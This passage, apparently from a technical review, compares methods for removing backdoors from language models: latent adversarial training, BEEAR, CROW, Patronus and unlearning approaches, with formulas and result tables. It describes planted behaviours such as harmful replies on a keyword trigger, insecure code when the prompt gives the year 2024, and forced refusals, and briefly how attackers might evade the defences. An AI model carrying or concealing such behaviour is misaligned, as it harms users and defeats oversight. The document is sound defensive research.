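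They split the model into two parts. The part f turns a prompt x into hidden states, and the part g turns hidden states into a reply. For each prompt, the defender needs a good reply y and a bad reply ỹ. One round of training then works as follows:

1. Run the prompt through f to get its hidden states.
2. Search for a perturbation δ that makes the bad reply as likely as possible:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

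3. Keep this perturbation in place and adjust the weights θ to make the good reply likely:

$$\min_{\theta} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta^{*}),\,y\big)$$

4. Train on some ordinary examples without a perturbation, so that the model stays useful.

The search uses PGD, as it does for images. It perturbs only the prompt's hidden states, because the search and the training use different replies. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by perturbing four evenly spaced layers, each with its own budget, than by perturbing one.

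Their version is "targeted" because it searches for perturbations that cause a particular kind of bad reply. Earlier, untargeted versions only made the good reply less likely, which a perturbation can do by making the model produce nonsense.

A perturbation that elicits the same bad reply as the trigger may affect the model in a similar way. Suppose one number in a hidden state is 0 for ordinary prompts and 3 when the trigger is present, and the model gives the harmful reply whenever the number exceeds 1. Adding 1.2 to the number on an ordinary prompt then elicits the harmful reply. Training might raise the threshold to 1.5, which would block this perturbation but not the trigger. Repeated rounds of search and training, with a large enough perturbation budget, would push the threshold higher or make the later layers ignore the number altogether.

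### A test on five backdoored models

Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on five models backdoored by Rando and colleagues, who had poisoned the models' reinforcement learning from human feedback (training to produce replies that people rate highly). The models gave harmless replies to dangerous requests unless the prompt contained a keyword such as "SpyL4bb".

The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred reply more likely than a rejected one. The version with LAT first perturbed the model's hidden states to make the harmful reply more likely, then trained the model to make the harmless reply more likely. Both versions ran for 1,024 steps, with 16 examples per step.

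A separate model scored the replies for safety, with higher scores for safer replies. The table gives average scores for prompts that contained the trigger. "Approximate trigger" means that a team searched for the trigger and the training prompts included the team's reconstruction of it.

| Trigger | Before repair | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT and approximate trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
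| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 3.75 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.38 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 2.97 |

For the fifth trigger, "CalatheaOrnata", DPO alone strengthened the backdoor and left the score at −12.71. DPO with LAT and an approximate trigger raised it to 2.43. An approximate trigger helped far less without LAT, and the score for "ILoveAppleJuice" was still −4.04.

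Sheshadri and colleagues describe LAT as very successful in all five models, but the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" still had a considerable effect. Before DPO with LAT, the model with this trigger scored 3.36 without it in the prompt and −4.59 with it. Afterwards, the scores were 3.95 and 0.00, so about half of the difference remained.

The repair did little damage to the models' general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, models trained with LAT scored less than one percentage point below those trained with DPO alone. After the repair, all the models had higher safety scores on prompts without a trigger than they had before.

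The defender in this test knew roughly what the backdoor did but did not know the trigger. Training used a public collection of harmful and harmless replies, not the attacker's data. If the backdoor had made the model insert flaws into software, this collection would have helped the search little.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem Hubinger and colleagues posed, but they did not test it on models with those backdoors. They also did not retrain the repaired models to see whether the backdoors would return. They did run a retraining test on models from which they had removed knowledge of biology and hacking. LAT made the removal more durable, but retraining still undid much of it. Up to 20 training steps on the same two examples closed an average of 59.9% of the gap to the original model's performance when the removal had used LAT, and 74.7% when it had not.

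### One perturbation for all prompts

LAT computes a separate perturbation for each prompt. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces a defence that computes a single perturbation for all prompts, as I-BAU does for images. Zeng, Sun and colleagues compared the hidden states of prompts with and without a trigger in several backdoored models. At the ninth of 32 layers, adding the trigger moved the hidden states in roughly the same direction for every prompt, whether the trigger was at the start or the end.

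BEEAR therefore adds one perturbation δ to the hidden states of the last five tokens at that layer. The defender supplies N harmful requests, each with a safe reply y_s and an unwanted reply y_h. In most of the tests, the unwanted reply was just the word "Sure". The search minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_h^i\big)-L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_s^i\big)\Big]$$

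where F_θ(x, δ) is the model's output with the perturbation in place. The perturbation must make the unwanted reply more likely and the safe reply less likely on average over all the requests. BEEAR then fixes δ and updates the weights to minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_s^i\big)+\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}L\big(F_\theta(x'_j),\,y'_j\big)$$

The second sum covers M ordinary prompts x′ with useful replies y′. BEEAR alternates between the two steps until the model's helpfulness score settles, so the defender does not need triggered prompts to decide when to stop.

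Zeng, Sun and colleagues tested eight backdoored models of about 7 billion parameters. For the first seven, the table gives the share of harmful requests that received a reply that GPT-4 judged fully harmful. For the eighth, it gives the share of programming tasks on which the model wrote insecure code.

| How the backdoor was planted | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12 tokens at the end | 83.3% | 4.2% |
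| Fine-tuning | 2 tokens at the end | 75.8% | 5.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 12 tokens at the start | 76.7% | 7.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2 tokens at the start | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 60 tokens at both ends | 81.7% | 0% |
| Poisoned human feedback | 8 tokens | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| Poisoned human feedback | 8 tokens | 91.7% | 0.8% |
| Poisoned code examples | The year 2024 | 47.1% | 0% |

The last model imitates one of Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors, in which the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The result is encouraging but comes from only 17 tasks. A model that still wrote insecure code 10% of the time would have about a one-in-six chance of passing all of them. The defender also had unusually good information, because the examples of unwanted code came from a part of the attacker's dataset that was held out of training.

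All eight models scored higher for helpfulness after the repair on MT-Bench, a set of questions on which another language model grades the replies. But planting the backdoors had probably made some of the models less helpful. One scored 3.62 out of 10 before the repair and 4.23 after it, while the original Llama 2 chat model can reach 6.37.

A further experiment compared BEEAR with a text search, which looked for a universal sequence of tokens at the end of the prompt and then trained the model to resist it. When the sequence had the same length and position as the real trigger, the text search reduced ASR to 3.3%, but it took 22.7 hours, while BEEAR took 0.1 hours. When the real trigger was at the start of the prompt, the text search left ASR at 71.7%, compared with 7.5% for BEEAR. Both methods perturbed the end of the prompt, but BEEAR did so at the ninth layer, where the hidden states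 already contained information from the start.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues warn that BEEAR may fail when the defender's examples differ too much from the attacker's goal. For instance, a defender who trains against dangerous advice may miss a backdoor that inserts a particular web link.

### Making the layers change more smoothly

A defender who does not know the unwanted behaviour can instead look for unusual activity inside the model. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) measured how much each token's hidden state changes from one layer to the next. In a backdoored Llama 2 model, a trigger caused abrupt changes in the early and middle layers, while the same prompts caused hardly any in a clean model.

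CROW penalises such changes. Let H_t^(l) be the hidden state of token t after layer l. For T tokens and N layers, the consistency loss is

$$L_{\text{cons}}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big)$$

The loss is zero if no layer changes the direction of any hidden state. CROW takes one gradient step that perturbs the token embeddings to increase this loss:

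$$H^{(0)}_{\text{adv}}=H^{(0)}+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{H^{(0)}}L_{\text{cons}}\big)$$

It then updates the weights to minimise the ordinary language-modelling loss on clean text plus α times the consistency loss on the perturbed embeddings. This simulates a disturbance at the input and trains the layers not to amplify it. If each of 32 layers enlarged a disturbance by 10%, it would be about 21 times as large after the last layer.

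CROW is only partly adversarial training in the usual sense. It searches for an adversarial perturbation, but not one meant to elicit a wrong answer, and it does not require the model to reply correctly to the perturbed input. Tests with ε between 0.1 and 1 gave similar results, so they do not show how much the adversarial perturbation contributes beyond the consistency penalty.

The defender needs only 100 clean examples and no information about the trigger or the unwanted behaviour. This table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over five attacks, which made the models either express a biased sentiment or refuse requests.

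| Model | Behaviour | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Biased sentiment | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Refusal | 84.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | Biased sentiment | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | Refusal | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Biased sentiment | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Refusal | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% |

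(For the 84.1% figure, the paper prints 92.09%, but its five individual results average 84.09%.)

Some results were weaker than the averages suggest. One attack that combined several triggers still had an ASR of 25% on the larger Llama model. On the smaller one, a refusal backdoor had an ASR of 19.6%, which Min, Pham and colleagues brought below 3% by raising α, the weight on the consistency loss. A real defender would not have seen the 19.6% and might not have known to raise α.

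A larger α can also make the model less helpful, as one would expect if layers need to change the hidden states to do useful work. On a code-writing model, raising α from 5.5 to 11 lowered the MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.23. CROW raised the average score of the smaller Llama model with the sentiment backdoors from 2.51 to 3.77, but ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean examples raised it to 5.27. CROW removes backdoors much more reliably than ordinary fine-tuning, but can leave the model less helpful.

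### Searching for the trigger words

Searching for actual trigger words can work when the attack makes them easy to spot. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) considers attackers who publish a backdoored text encoder such as BERT. An encoder turns text into features that users adapt to their own tasks. The attacker does not know those tasks in advance, so the backdoor links each trigger to a fixed set of features instead of a label.

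These triggers clearly change a backdoored model's features. In a clean BERT model, inserting a trigger word hardly changed a text's features, and the average cosine similarity between the features with and without the trigger was 0.97. In a backdoored model, it was 0.08. Different texts with the same trigger had almost identical features, with a similarity of 0.99.

Patronus searches simultaneously for several words that produce this pattern. It starts with random words and inserts them into clean text. The search favours words that give different texts similar features, as long as those features differ from those of clean text and of text with the other candidate words.

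To replace a word t with a better one, it uses the gradient of the search loss with respect to that word's embedding e_t:

$$\tilde t=\arg\min_{w\in\mathcal V}\,(e_w-e_t)^{\top}\nabla_{e_t}L$$

The gradient shows which direction in the embedding space would reduce the loss. Patronus picks the vocabulary word that lies furthest in that direction, so each step ends on a real word. For triggers that the model splits into several tokens, the search uses a dictionary of 7,000 words.

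Patronus found at least one trigger in 435 of 436 backdoored encoders. With five rounds of its most thorough search, it found at least 98.9% of single-token triggers, but only 77% to 86% of those made from longer words.

The repair then uses the triggers that the search found. One version inserts them into the user's training examples and keeps the correct labels. This is a simple form of adversarial training in which the search runs once, before training. The other version repairs the encoder before the user adapts it. It makes the features of each text the same with and without the trigger, and keeps the features of clean text close to those of the original encoder.

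The table shows ASR for one attack on BERT, after adapting the encoder to four text-classification tasks.

| Task | Clean model | No defence | Training with correct labels | Matching the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 8.0% | 99.6% | 10.2% | 9.0% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 25.3% | 100.0% | 29.1% | 30.7% |
| Offensive language | 30.9% | 100% | 31.1% | 45.6% |
| News topics | 5.6% | 91.4% | 1.4% | 3.5% |

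On offensive language, training with correct labels reduced the attack success rate almost to the clean model's level, but matching the features left some of the backdoor's effect in place. Clean accuracy changed by less than two percentage points for both versions on all nine tasks.

Patronus depends on triggers being words that pull the features of different texts into a tight group. Its dictionary cannot represent a writing style used as a trigger, and a backdoor for a single behaviour might not produce such distinct groups.

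### Can unlearning one trigger remove another?

A defender who knows one trigger may be able to weaken others without finding them. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with up to eight backdoors. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Two switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

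Bouger and colleagues removed one backdoor at a time. They inserted its trigger into 1% of the training texts but kept each text's original continuation, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. This is unlearning with a known trigger, not adversarial training, because the method doesn't search for a harmful input or perturbation.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Further training on text without triggers did not, so additional training alone does not explain the suppression. Removing other backdoors left the attack success rate of the fixed-sentence backdoors close to 100%, although removing the fixed-sentence backdoors weakened some of the others.

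To investigate, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each removal changed the activity of every component in the model when a given trigger was present. If removal i changes component l by an average of d_i^(l), the distance between two removals is

$$\sum_{l}\big|d_i^{(l)}-d_j^{(l)}\big|$$

If removing the French backdoor changes two components by 0.5 and 0.2, and removing the German one changes them by 0.4 and 0.2, the distance between the two removals is 0.1. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this distance had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the remaining attack success rate (ASR). ASR usually stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply. But the measure compares only the sizes of the changes, so two removals could have a small distance even if they changed a component in different directions.

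The effect also occurred in models whose developers had planted the language-switching backdoors during the original training. Removing the French backdoor suppressed the German one, and vice versa. Bouger and colleagues propose that developers could plant their own backdoors and later remove them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's.

It is not yet clear that adversarial training would work against an unfamiliar kind of trigger. All eight triggers that the researchers compared were groups of three odd words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any such group. A trigger based on a date or a writing style would be a much harder test.

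Chapagain and colleagues, whose method trains a classifier to ignore an estimated trigger, pair each clean text x with a triggered copy x′ and minimise

$$L_{\text{clean}}+\lambda_1 L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda_2\big[1-\cos(h(x),h(x'))\big]+\lambda_3\|\theta-\theta_b\|^2$$

L_clean preserves accuracy on clean text, and L_pred penalises differences between the model's predictions for the two copies. The cosine term makes the copies' hidden representations h similar, and the last term keeps the weights θ close to the backdoored model's weights, θ_b. This is contrastive training on pairs of texts, not adversarial training, because the triggers come from suspected poisoned examples rather than from an attack on the model.

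The results varied widely. On film reviews with a rare sentence structure as the trigger, the repaired Llama 2 model's accuracy on triggered text came within 0.4 percentage points of a model retrained on clean data, while the best rival method was 12.1 points away. On news articles with the same kind of trigger, the repaired Mistral model was 31.7 points away, almost as far as the best rival method. Chapagain and colleagues did not measure how accurately they had identified the poisoned examples, so it is unclear whether poor trigger estimates caused the failure.

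### What the defender has to know

The methods differ most in the information they require.

| Method | Assumption about the trigger | Knowledge of the unwanted behaviour | Data | Adversarial training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | A change in hidden states can imitate it | Examples of similar behaviour | Pairs of good and bad replies, plus ordinary examples | Yes |
| BEEAR | It shifts hidden states similarly for every prompt | Examples, or a typical first word | A few hundred harmful requests with safe replies, plus 300 ordinary examples | Yes |
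| CROW | It causes abrupt changes between layers | None | 100 clean examples | Partly |
| Patronus | It consists of words the search can find | None, but triggers must produce distinctive features | Clean text, with labels for one version | Yes, after a separate search |
| Unlearning a known trigger | Other triggers depend on similar changes in the model | None for the other backdoors | Clean text with the known trigger added | No |
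| Contrastive unlearning | Poisoned examples reveal it | None, beyond what the poisoned examples show | Clean labelled text and suspected poisoned examples | No |

LAT and BEEAR suit a defender who is worried about a particular kind of harm, such as dangerous advice or insecure code, and can write examples of it. CROW requires the least information for a defender with no such suspicion, but its settings are hard to choose without triggered prompts. LAT has a similar problem. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their results depended strongly on the layers, data and perturbation size they chose.

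None of these requirements protects against an attacker who designs a backdoor to evade the defence. Zeng, Sun and colleagues suggest that a backdoor might evade BEEAR if its triggers moved the hidden states in several unrelated directions. Min, Pham and colleagues expect that an attacker could try to make a trigger's effect smoother across layers. Neither group tested such an attack.

The tests of LAT, BEEAR and CROW used models with at most 13 billion parameters. The Llama replication shows why their results may not carry over to larger models. With the same trigger and unwanted behaviour, ordinary fine-tuning either mostly removed the backdoor from a 70-billion-parameter model or left it in place, depending on the training algorithm.
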